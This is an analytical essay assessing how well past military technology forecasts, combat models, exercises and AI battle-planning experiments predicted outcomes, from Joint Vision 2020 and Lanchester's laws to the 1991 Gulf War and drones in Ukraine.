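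*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) goes further and argues that the US Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, an ambitious programme that later failed, would not be ready for decades. That may be true, but an average score of 0.76 for single technologies does not show that anyone could have predicted this. If a programme needs five such technologies and their chances are independent, those chances multiply, and it would get all five on time only 25% of the time. Technologies often share the same underlying advances, which improves the odds, but a programme can still fail when most of the forecasts behind it were right.

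### Accuracy over longer periods

The best direct comparison is a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise. Forecasts up to ten years ahead were right 38 to 39% of the time, and those for eleven years or more only 14%. Both rates are far below 0.76, but the test was much stricter because an event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026, while Kott and Perconti's judges would have accepted an arrival in 2001.

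Two studies of even longer forecasts found higher accuracy. In 2002, Albright found that predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than about 50% correct in other fields. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 yes-or-no predictions about mental health care after thirty years and found that 13 were right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

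Forecasts probably become less accurate the more years ahead they are made, as Fye and colleagues found when they scored forecasts by the same test. Across studies, though, accuracy depends more on the test used than on the number of years. Forecasters are fairly good at predicting that something will eventually exist, but poor at predicting when.

Kott thinks numerical performance may be easier to predict than new capabilities. He plotted weapons from longbows to tanks by the energy they can direct at a target per second, relative to their weight. Since the 1830s this figure has doubled about every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow to roughly two and a half times its current level in twenty years. But he fitted the curve to past weapons and has not yet tested it on later ones, and it doesn't measure whether a weapon can find a target.

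### A failing grade for Joint Vision 2020

Andrew Bacevich, a historian who headed the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy research group, assessed the Pentagon's doctrine rather than its technology. His 2020 essay in The American Conservative, *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, identifies one distinctive idea in the document, that superior information guarantees superiority in battle. He concedes that the march to Baghdad in 2003 went much as promised, but says that within weeks the campaign had become "a bloody and inconclusive slog". He calls the document a hoax that the Pentagon played on itself.

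Bacevich used no scale and judged whole wars, whose results depended on political decisions that no doctrine controls. He also admits that the forces had not fully put the doctrine into practice when the wars began. Even so, his verdict is hard to reject, because the doctrine promised dominance in every kind of operation, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan. A narrower claim, that better information helps to defeat a regular army quickly, would have held up in 2003. O'Hanlon criticises such thinking in Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), saying it influenced Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, to insist on a small invasion force.

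Kott and Perconti's judges gave predictions about command and control a score of 0.81, while Bacevich judged the doctrine built on the same technology a failure. Both can be right, because the networks worked but American commanders could not use them to identify insurgents or work out how to end the war. Bacevich also notes that the photographs in the doctrine document show carriers, tanks and single-seat fighters, so it did not forecast that these older forces would disappear.

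### Base rates for new forecasts

A base rate is the share of similar past forecasts that came true, and it gives a starting point for judging a new one. The studies supply these rates.

| Kind of forecast | How often right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An information technology will exist in 20 to 30 years | 0.87 (average mark) | A tested, commercial or experimental system exists by the deadline |
| A weapon, vehicle or means of protection will exist in 20 to 30 years | 0.65 (average mark) | The same |
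| A technology will arrive around a given year, up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% | Arrival close to that year |
| A technology will arrive around a given year, 11 or more years ahead | 14% | The same |
| A technology will improve by 50 to 100% in 20 years | 0 of 8 | O'Hanlon's own grade |
| A technology will improve only moderately in 20 years | 17 of 19 | O'Hanlon's own grade |

None of these studies gives an accuracy rate for the most important claims, that a technology will decide battles or make tanks and warships obsolete. The record of past forecasts gives respectable support to a prediction that drones able to pick their own targets will exist by 2035, but no comparable support to a prediction that they will replace armoured brigades by then.

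### What the war in Ukraine would change

All this grading predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. O'Hanlon's revised grade for robotics would not change today, because "revolutionary" is already the top of his scale. But his comment that drones mattered only in "niche areas" is out of date now that Ukraine makes millions of them a year. His original forecast of only "high" progress therefore looks like a worse mistake than it did in 2018.

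His grades for armour, ships and engines would probably not change, which is a serious fault in the method. They measure how much a technology improved, not how useful it remained. If armour gets 10% better while a $500 drone becomes able to hit the gaps in it, the grade for armour is still "moderate". A technology usually becomes obsolete because of somebody else's technology, so a list like this can miss obsolescence completely.

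Some of Kott and Perconti's judges might give higher scores today. One gave only 0.3 to the prediction that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts. Fried, in a 2025 paper for the Hudson Institute, reports that both armies in Ukraine increasingly use ground drones, though for supply work. But the deadline was 2020, so anything that arrived in 2023 was still late, and the average should not change much.

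Bacevich's grade would also stand, because a war between two other armies cannot show that a promise of American dominance came true. Analysts disagree about whether drones amount to a revolution. Fried calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but doubts that their dominance will last as defences improve. An article in War Room (2025), a US Army War College journal, argues that drones add new tactical abilities without influencing strategic outcomes. Another, in War on the Rocks, suggests that drones' apparent dominance may be due to armies having forgotten how to use combined arms. None of them denies that the technology arrived, but they disagree about how it affected the war, which a technology forecast cannot settle.

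### O'Hanlon's forecast for 2040

In 2018 O'Hanlon repeated the exercise for 2020 to 2040, keeping his 29 technologies and adding ten, among them artificial intelligence, quantum computing and offensive cyber operations. He expected computers and robotics to keep advancing quickly and AI to start doing so too, while most sensors and large vehicles would improve slowly. He wrote that "the revolution may really happen this time", but also that the sum of the changes "may or may not add up to a revolution", which no outcome could prove wrong. His figures for particular technologies are easier to check. For example, he expected 3D printing to cut the supplies an army needs by 10 to 20% and transport aircraft to improve by 10 to 25% on most measures.

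A quarter of the way through the forecast period, O'Hanlon's forecast is strongest on robotics. He noted that small quadcopters cost only hundreds of dollars, that armies could afford to use many at once and that defences against them were underdeveloped. He was less accurate about rail guns, which fire projectiles using electricity instead of explosives. He thought they might "soon" replace traditional guns on some large ships, but no navy has done this.

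His emphasis was also somewhat off. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, published a month before the invasion, O'Hanlon (2022) argued that any revolution by 2040 would be digital, and he worried most about a crippling cyberattack at the start of a war. That danger remains untested, because the United States has not fought an opponent with comparable means. The most visible change came instead from cheap drones carrying ordinary explosives. These depend on digital technology, so he deserves some credit. By August 2026, according to *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026), he was discussing both a "close fight revolution" and the limits of using drones in place of manoeuvre.

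O'Hanlon has underestimated how quickly autonomy would advance. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States might be about a decade from being able to build a robot that could decide when to shoot and whom to kill. In 2022 O'Hanlon wrote that this was "likely still close to a decade away", which moved the date from about 2026 to about 2032. But *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article from the US Army War College, describes a Russian reconnaissance drone, the Z-16E, that already has software to detect, identify and track targets automatically for the Lancet attack drone. Adding an instruction to attack whatever the software identifies is a small technical step, though making the identifications reliable is a much larger one. Selva spoke only of being able to build such a robot, and his original date for that looks about right.

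## Mathematical models, tests and exercises

Military analysts use equations, simulations, test ranges and exercises to judge before a war who would win a battle. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the best-known equations during the First World War, and much of the argument for drone swarms still depends on them.

### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester's square law describes a fight in which every unit can always find an enemy to shoot at. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out for a red force of R units and a green force of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so the rates of loss are:

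dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity, rR² − gG², that stays the same throughout the battle. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. Suppose 300 red tanks meet 100 green ones. Red's strength is 90,000r and green's is 10,000g, so a green tank has to be nine times as effective as a red one to make the fight even. The factor is nine because red has three times as many guns and green has to spread its fire over three times as many targets.

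The linear law applies when the difficulty of finding targets limits how many each side hits. Gunners who fire blindly into a wood hit more when there are more enemies in it. Red still has three times as many guns, but each green gun now also has three times as many targets to hit. In the equations, each side's losses depend on the product of the two sides' numbers, and rR − gG stays constant. Green therefore needs only three times Red's effectiveness per gun to match Red.

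A battle can mix aimed and unaimed fire. MacKay suggests that tanks hidden at the edge of a wood could aim at their attackers, who would have to fire back blindly. Tactics can also stop the larger side from using all its units at once. In another of MacKay's examples, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins under the square law if all the units fight at once. If green can fight half of red's force at a time, it wins both fights and keeps nearly 60% of its units.

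Crowding has a similar effect. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) describes a model that shifts from the square law to the linear one as a battle turns into a series of one-on-one duels. Crowding could limit a swarm of 1,000 drones in this way if only 100 can get within range at once. The other 900 can replace losses but add no firepower while they wait.

Neither law fits real battles very well. MacKay reports poor fits for Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944, perhaps because the laws assume constant, uniform slaughter, while well-recorded battles tend to consist of many small fights. Other analysts estimate from battle data how much numbers matter. MacKay cites values from one study of a range of battles, which imply that strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7. A side outnumbered three to one would then need only 2.2 times the quality, less than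 even the linear law requires. But the best-fitting values vary so much between battles that MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular battle. They are more useful for showing which assumption an argument depends on.

Missile battles at sea need a different kind of model, because ships fire in volleys and can shoot down some incoming missiles. Salvo models subtract the missiles that the defenders stop and count the rest as hits. If a group of ships can stop 20 accurate missiles at once, a volley of 20 scores no hits and a volley of 30 scores 10. Firing first or having a modest advantage in numbers can decide the battle.

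Simulated swarms have thresholds too. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) sent one swarm towards a valuable target and a second to intercept it, and varied the weapons' ranges and rates of fire. They found sharp boundaries between success and failure, often in places that neither intuition nor simple calculation would predict. They stress that these boundaries are properties of the models, and that checking them against real drones is a separate task.

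### RAND's case for cheap mass

In January 2026 Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They considered what would happen if AI meant human brainpower was no longer a bottleneck in war. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They based their preliminary assessment on theory, history and costs rather than on a trial.

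ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's main example, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters lose to 950 cheaper ones. The better aircraft have a nine-to-one advantage in lethality, about the same as the German Me 262 jet's over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to beat the jets. The RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated rival.

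RAND also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The table applies that ratio to the two fleets and shows the result of the battle under each law.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 better aircraft | 810,000 | 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 cheaper aircraft | 902,500 | 950 |
| Result | The cheaper side wins with about 304 left | The better side wins with about 194 left |
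| Cheaper aircraft needed for an even fight | 900 | 2,700 |
| Their cost compared with the 300 better aircraft | 64% | 191% |

The argument for the cheap fleet depends on the square law, because under the linear law, matching the better aircraft with cheap ones would cost nearly twice as much as buying the better aircraft.

The result also depends on what "nine to one" means. ScienceBlog says the better aircraft can kill nine enemies for each loss. If that ratio held however many enemies they faced, the linear law would apply and the 950 would lose. Under the square law, each better aircraft kills nine times as fast as an enemy aircraft, but because the better aircraft are outnumbered, they destroy only about two enemies for each loss.

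The square law is more plausible in the air than on the ground, because an aircraft is easier to find than a tank in a wood. But stealth weakens the case for it, since cheap aircraft that cannot detect their opponents gain little from their numbers. MacKay shows that even when both sides can aim, a battle between a small, superior force and a larger one may follow something closer to the linear law, at least at first, because the small force has targets all around it while the larger force cannot bring all its weapons to bear.

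The nine-to-one ceiling may also be too low. The Pentagon panel that Watts cites put the advantage of guided weapons as high as 20 to one, although that was against ground targets and not in a duel. To offset a 20-to-one advantage, an opponent would need about 4.5 times the numbers under the square law and 20 times under the linear law.

Robotic aircraft need no ejection seats or pilot training, and armed forces could store them for years like missiles. But they still need weapons, bases and maintenance, and RAND warns the Pentagon against adding expensive extras, since the low price depends partly on leaving them out. If the cost ratio fell from 4.7 to below three, the cheap fleet would no longer be the better buy, even under the square law.

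RAND expects AI to thicken the fog of war by making forces harder to find. It describes "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception continuously by moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. One reason to expect hiders to do well is that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can guarantee the best answer quickly as the problem grows. But that rules out only perfect solutions, and a rough answer may be good enough for an attacker willing to risk a cheap drone. Planning a convincing deception can also be a hard computing problem.

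An earlier article in War on the Rocks gives a more practical reason. Software that detects fakes needs to learn from genuine examples. An enemy can limit the opportunities to collect them, or add signs of fakery to its real signals.

Decoys can be valuable under Lanchester's square law. By MacKay's formula for mixed forces, adding 100 unarmed decoys to 100 armed drones doubles the force's fighting strength, because the enemy wastes half its fire on decoys. This works only while the enemy cannot tell them from the armed drones.

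However, RAND's conclusion about hiding weakens its case for quantity. If good deception makes targets scarce, battles will follow the linear law more closely, and numbers will count for less. Both conclusions could hold if aircraft remain easy to find while ground forces become harder to find, but then the fighter example is weak evidence about tanks or infantry.

RAND expects "mission command" to survive, with senior commanders setting the aims and local units working out how to achieve them. It does not expect a single AI general or swarms that act without direction. AI can improve decisions at both levels, but front-line units and headquarters will each still know things the other does not. This seems right as long as jamming and damage limit communications. A perfect network would remove much of that difference, but Owens's failed promise of one is a reason not to plan on it.

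The study is more hopeful about cyber defence. An attacker now needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. AI could help defenders more than attackers by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. But armed forces rely on a lot of old code, so attackers might benefit first. AI security systems would also become targets, and an attacker who took one over might gain access to the whole network.

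### From Assault Breaker to Millennium Challenge

Assault Breaker, the American project that impressed Soviet analysts, tested together much of the chain from sensor to weapon. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an airborne radar, Pave Mover, could track moving tank columns and guide a missile to them by data link. The missile carried small guided weapons to attack individual tanks. In a test at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982, these weapons reportedly hit all five parked tanks in a group.

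That was a technical achievement, but the tanks were stationary, on a desert range in friendly territory. The test therefore could not show how the system would perform against forests, decoys or jamming, or whether the radar aircraft would survive near Soviet air defences.

The parts of Assault Breaker had more success than the complete system, which nobody has yet used against the large, well-defended armoured columns it was designed to stop. Pave Mover developed into the JSTARS radar aircraft, which flew in the 1991 Gulf War while still in development, and the Skeet anti-tank weapon was later used in an air-dropped bomb. The US Army also used its new long-range missile in the Gulf War, but with unguided bomblets. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003) say in *Transformation and Transition* that stealth, precision strike and better surveillance together let the United States change the rules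 of conventional warfare in that war. They wrote their history for DARPA, the agency that had run Assault Breaker.

In March 1997 the US Army tested a digital network on a full brigade. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division fitted their vehicles with computers that showed friendly positions and shared reports of the enemy. They fought mock battles at Fort Irwin, California, using lasers instead of live ammunition. Many of the brigade's digital messages never arrived, and testers found no convincing evidence that it had killed more of the enemy, suffered fewer losses or moved faster than ordinary brigades.

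The equipment was unfinished, and the opposing force was based at Fort Irwin and fought there all year. The trial also compared the brigade with units that had visited earlier, which was a poor substitute for having the same brigade fight the same battles without the computers. It could therefore have missed a real benefit. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units used a descendant of the system and valued it, mainly because it showed them the positions that friendly units reported. It helped much less in finding the enemy.

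Millennium Challenge 2002 tested ideas for fast, information-rich operations against a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in live exercises and computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid American eavesdropping, then attacked first with a large volley of missiles and a swarm of small boats. The usual count is 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier, though some accounts give 19.

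The organisers refloated the fleet and continued because troops were waiting to carry out live landings. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by making his side expose some of its air defences. The American side won, and the official report later acknowledged that the restrictions had in effect scripted the ending.

The sinking itself is also open to question. Defenders of the reset argue that the simulation put the fleet unrealistically close to the shore and did not represent its close-in defences properly. The Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles and drones at American warships for more than a year from late 2023 without sinking any. However, those attacks were much smaller than Van Riper's, and a salvo model would predict little damage from volleys that the defenders have enough interceptors to stop. The attacks show that American defences work against small volleys,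 but they do not show what would happen if a large one exhausted those defences.

### Ukrainian drone crews in Estonia

Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. A Ukrainian team of about ten people joined the opposing side. According to an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal in February 2026, the team destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in simulation and made 30 other strikes in about half a day. One organiser said the opposing side as a whole had eliminated two battalions in a day.

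These numbers are striking for a team of ten, but they do not show that it defeated a force of 16,000. A tank company has about 14 tanks, so 17 armoured vehicles is slightly more than one company's worth. Many soldiers also made the team's job easy by moving in the open and leaving tents and vehicles uncamouflaged.

The total also depends on how the exercise counted hits. In Ukraine, most FPV drones fail to reach their targets, often because of jamming. If the exercise counted every simulated attack as a success but only a third would have worked in combat, the total would fall from 17 vehicles to about six. Russian forces also hunt Ukrainian drone crews with artillery, bombs and drones, so the crews have to hide, move and replace their dead, and cannot work as fast as crews in an exercise.

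Losing even six vehicles to a team of ten in half a day would be serious. The exercise is good evidence that these NATO units were unprepared for drones that Ukrainian and Russian soldiers face every day. It is weaker evidence that armoured units are obsolete, because it did not test what they could do after a few months of practice with camouflage, jammers and interceptors.

### AI planners against human staffs

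The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 compared AI with people at the "decide" step of the chain. The task was to produce "courses of action", outline plans that set out, for example, which aircraft should attack a target, by what route and with what support.

In the second experiment, military staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making them about 400 times as fast per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all the AI plans were completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Some of the human plans were also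 unsound, so the two accounts can both be true.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. In one case only 70% of the solutions were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and one person checking each solution for a minute would need five hours per problem to find them. Newman and colleagues warned about this kind of queue, but a commander who needs only two or three good options can ignore most of the list.

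The third experiment, in Las Vegas that September, gave the most widely quoted result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by people. It also reports that AI could produce plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, which favours the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports other caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks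 and data.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best tools did not. That advantage should carry over to war. But the company that scored 97% had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the written material into a form its software could use, and nobody will do that for a headquarters receiving contradictory reports during a battle.

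Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan it can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and the errors were independent, 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, still think that AI could make headquarters smaller, easier to disperse and harder to detect by their radio signals. They would cut the staff who produce information and largely keep those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. They warn that a small staff copes worse with a broken network link or the loss of a section chief. They propose trying this in one headquarters, which would be a better test than another two-week experiment.

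Combat has since confirmed the speed of AI targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude model, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

### Which way the errors ran

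Trials run by a new system's developers tend to favour it. Assault Breaker was tested against parked tanks on a friendly range, and the best DASH tool had clean data. Similar problems were common when Assault Breaker began. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* reviewed 13 joint tests completed between 1972 and 1981, and listed unrealistic conditions and the neglect of critical issues among the main threats to their usefulness. Failure in such favourable conditions is therefore strong evidence against a system, unless there is a very good explanation for it.

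The Fort Irwin results were probably biased against the new system, because the equipment was immature and the opponent unusually practised. DASH may also have been biased against AI in one respect, because the companies had only two weeks to build their tools. AI models have also improved considerably since September 2025.

Millennium Challenge probably made the fleet too easy to sink at first, and then made the opponent too easy to beat. Hedgehog very likely overstated what ten drone operators could do in a real battle, because they were safe from attack in the exercise. It may also have understated the danger from an enemy with hundreds of such teams.

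Lanchester's square law exaggerates the value of numbers when targets are hard to find or only part of a force can fight at once. The linear law understates that value in open sky or water. Anyone who uses either law to justify a purchase should show how often the weapons will find targets, which people who argue for swarms today rarely do.

An exercise in which the opponent can act freely is better for finding a weakness than for measuring it. Van Riper's attack showed that a fleet could be vulnerable to a large surprise volley, and Hedgehog showed that some NATO troops did not know how to hide from drones. Neither result depends much on the exact number of ships or vehicles. To estimate losses, an army would have to let both sides jam each other and hunt each other's drone crews. It would also have to repeat the same battle many times, changing one thing at a time, as Stephen Biddle did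 with a simulation of a 1991 tank battle.

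## The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. The coalition bombed for 38 days from 17 January before its main ground attack, which lasted 100 hours. It had 795,000 troops, of whom 240 died. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, reports that every published forecast of casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten. Some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

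The war was also the first large combat test of stealth aircraft, precision weapons and airborne radar used together, so all sides in the debate about a revolution in warfare have cited it since.

### Two official investigations

The US Air Force commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), an independent study led by the historian Eliot Cohen. Its researchers had unusually good access to people and records, and they built a database covering 862 numbered targets, with more than a million pieces of information about which aircraft attacked what, when and with which bombs. The database recorded the attacks and was not meant to measure their results.

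GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) tried to establish what the strikes recorded in the Survey had achieved. GAO matched them with wartime damage reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency, interviewed 108 pilots, and compared this evidence with what the Pentagon and the manufacturers had claimed. It could match only 357 of the 862 targets, and hardly anyone had checked the damage reports on the ground after the war. Several kinds of aircraft had often bombed a target before anyone assessed it, so GAO usually could not tell which bomb had done the damage. The report is more useful for showing that a claim lacks support than for ranking weapons.

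The Pentagon said 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits had no supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, so the true rate was between 55% and 80%. F-117s also released their bombs on only 75% of planned strikes. Multiplying the two rates gives GAO's best-known figure, a 41 to 60% chance that a planned strike would hit. The Pentagon's and GAO's figures differ partly because the Pentagon counted bombs dropped and GAO counted strikes planned. GAO's figure is more useful to a commander deciding how many aircraft to send.

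The claim for the Tomahawk cruise missile was more misleading. Its 98% success rate covered only launches, and apparently meant that 282 of 288 missiles had begun their flight properly. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs estimated that 85% had hit. The later figure is secret, but GAO reports that, among the missiles analysts could assess, about as many failed to arrive as hit, so no more than about half of these can have hit. Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser guidance kit as "one target, one bomb", but in GAO's sample of 20 targets, every target received at least two bombs, and the average was four.

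Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticized GAO's 1996 summary for making stealth and guided weapons look no better than older, cheaper ones. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but the criticism had some merit. GAO rated each aircraft by how many of its targets were destroyed, and the cheap F-16 came out slightly ahead of the F-117. But both aircraft attacked 78 of the same targets, and each could get credit for damage the other had done.

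### What 8% of the bombs achieved

Watts gives a total of more than 230,000 munitions, of which 92% were unguided by GAO's count. (Elsewhere GAO gives a ratio of one guided munition to 19 unguided, which would make the guided share 5%.) If guided weapons were 12 to 20 times as effective as unguided ones, as a Pentagon panel cited by Watts estimated, and both kinds had similar targets, the guided 8% would account for 51% to 63% of the targets destroyed. Texas Instruments claimed nearly half for its laser-guided bombs alone, which is plausible, but GAO found that nobody had compiled the data to check it.

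Guided bombs were expensive. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average and an unguided one $649, so even 12 to 20 unguided bombs cost less, at $7,800 to $13,000. Guidance could still save money overall by reducing the number of flights, and it exposed fewer crews to enemy fire. But guided weapons, a small share of the munitions used, accounted for 84% of munitions spending, and commanders rationed them, telling some pilots to use them only on valuable targets such as tanks and artillery.

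### Where the chain broke

The coalition did best against targets that were large, fixed and easy to find on a map. Within days it had cut Iraq's electricity generation from about 9,500 megawatts to 2,500. The coalition had mostly finished the "detect", "identify" and "locate" steps for such targets before the war began.

Iraq's mobile Scud missiles were the opposite case. During the war, American commanders announced that aircraft had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, according to a later account in Time. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. But GAO, the Survey and the Pentagon's own report to Congress found no confirmed kills of mobile launchers.

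The launches were easy to detect because they lit up the night sky, but a launch crew could drive five miles away in ten minutes. As the same magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* points out, an aircraft arriving then might have to search 78 square miles. Controllers sent F-15s 42 times to an area from which a Scud had just been launched, and the aircrews found something to attack only eight times. Many of the vehicles they took for launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or something similar. Faster or more accurate bombs would have helped very little, because the problem was finding and identifying the target.

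The Survey and the Pentagon nonetheless credited the hunt with suppressing the launches, which fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one. GAO was sceptical because the number of launches each day was not consistently related to the number of anti-Scud flights. That does not rule out suppression, since crews might have hidden for weeks after a few frightening nights. But the rate rose again to three a day in the last week, so Iraq had kept launchers and missiles in reserve.

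Aircraft attacked fewer than 15% of Iraq's nuclear facilities because American intelligence did not know about the rest.

Planning was slow too. Staff in Riyadh needed about two days to turn a list of targets into each day's air tasking order, a document of several hundred pages that told aircraft where to go and what to bomb. The Navy's carriers could not receive such a long message quickly, so aircraft flew copies out to them. A two-day cycle was fast enough for bombing a power station but too slow for troops in the desert, who could move, so planners marked out "kill boxes" and let pilots look for targets there. Pilots made roughly 37,500 strikes this way.

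This moved the "identify" step into the cockpit, where it often failed. After early losses to guns and portable missiles, commanders kept most aircraft at high altitude. From there, pilots could not always tell a tank from a truck or see whether a target had already been hit. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity also interfered with infrared sensors and lasers.

Damage assessment was as weak as Krepinevich said. Commanders used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target destroyed, partly because they ordered further strikes when they did not know whether the first had worked. The CIA later estimated from aerial photographs that twelve Iraqi divisions had lost 43% of their tanks before the ground attack. However, its analysts counted any tank that had not moved as destroyed, including those that had broken down or that their crews had abandoned. The three Republican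 Guard divisions in the study, which were among Iraq's best troops, had lost only 13 to 30%.

All of this happened in very favourable conditions. The coalition had almost six months to deploy and, as Krepinevich stressed, to connect its systems. Iraq did nothing to interfere and did little or no jamming. There is cloud below 3,000 feet over Baghdad 9% of the time, compared with 33% at the Osan air base in South Korea and 64% at St Petersburg. The Soviet theorists had been thinking about a war in Europe, where cloud would often have hidden targets from laser-guided bombs.

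### Technology or Iraqi mistakes

Many observers nevertheless believed the war was the first use of a reconnaissance-strike complex. William Perry, who had overseen Pentagon research in the late 1970s and became defence secretary in 1994, was among the first to credit the victory to the new technology, some of which he had sponsored. The best example of such a complex at work may be the fighting around Khafji, a Saudi town that Iraqi troops seized at the end of January. A JSTARS radar aircraft tracked armoured columns moving up behind them, and coalition aircraft attacked the columns before they could join the battle. This was close to what Assault Breaker's designers had intended, though the Iraqi army had almost no defence against air attack.

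Biddle objected that bombing could not explain why coalition losses in the ground attack were so low. Some 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better tanks could not explain the low losses either, because the US Marines attacked with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. Iraqi incompetence alone was also not enough, because other armies had fought just as badly and still inflicted loss rates at least ten times as high as the coalition's.

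His answer was that new technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The reasoning, which he developed in his 2004 book *Military Power*, goes back to the First World War. Machine guns and artillery made it suicidal to cross open ground in a mass, but by 1918 armies had found ways to survive. Cover keeps gunners from seeing their targets, which they must do before they can aim. Dispersal reduces the casualties from each shell. If the same number of soldiers spread out over four times the area, a shell that lands among them hits about a quarter as many. With combined arms, artillery forces the defenders to shelter while the infantry moves, tanks destroy machine guns, and infantry clears out the hidden soldiers who might destroy the tanks.

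Better weapons are far deadlier than older ones against troops who neglect these methods, but much less effective against troops who use them well. So Biddle expected technology to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but to change little in a war between two skilled ones. This forecast contradicts Ogarkov's. One weakness in Biddle's argument is that dispersal helps less once guided weapons are cheap enough to use on a single soldier, which they were not in 1991.

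### Fighting 73 Easting again

Biddle's main evidence was a battle on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting. In a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade in prepared positions. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew.

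The Iraqis had made elementary mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles marked each position on the flat plain and did not stop modern shells. Their outposts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so when the first tanks blew up, many apparently assumed it was another air raid and stayed under cover.

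Researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the US Army and DARPA surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the American participants and reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Analysts could then simulate it again on a computer with selected details changed. They tested two Iraqi mistakes, the poor positions and the lack of warning.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantage removed | American vehicles lost |
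|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | None | 2 |
| Lack of warning only | None | 5 |
| Poor positions only | None | About 2 |
| Neither | None | Almost 50 |
| Both | Thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | Thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both | Close formation (the attackers arrive strung out) | More than 25 |

In simulation, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles against a defence that made neither mistake, even though they still had all their technology. Thermal sights could see through the sandstorm, but they could not detect Iraqi tanks hidden below ground level until the attackers were close.

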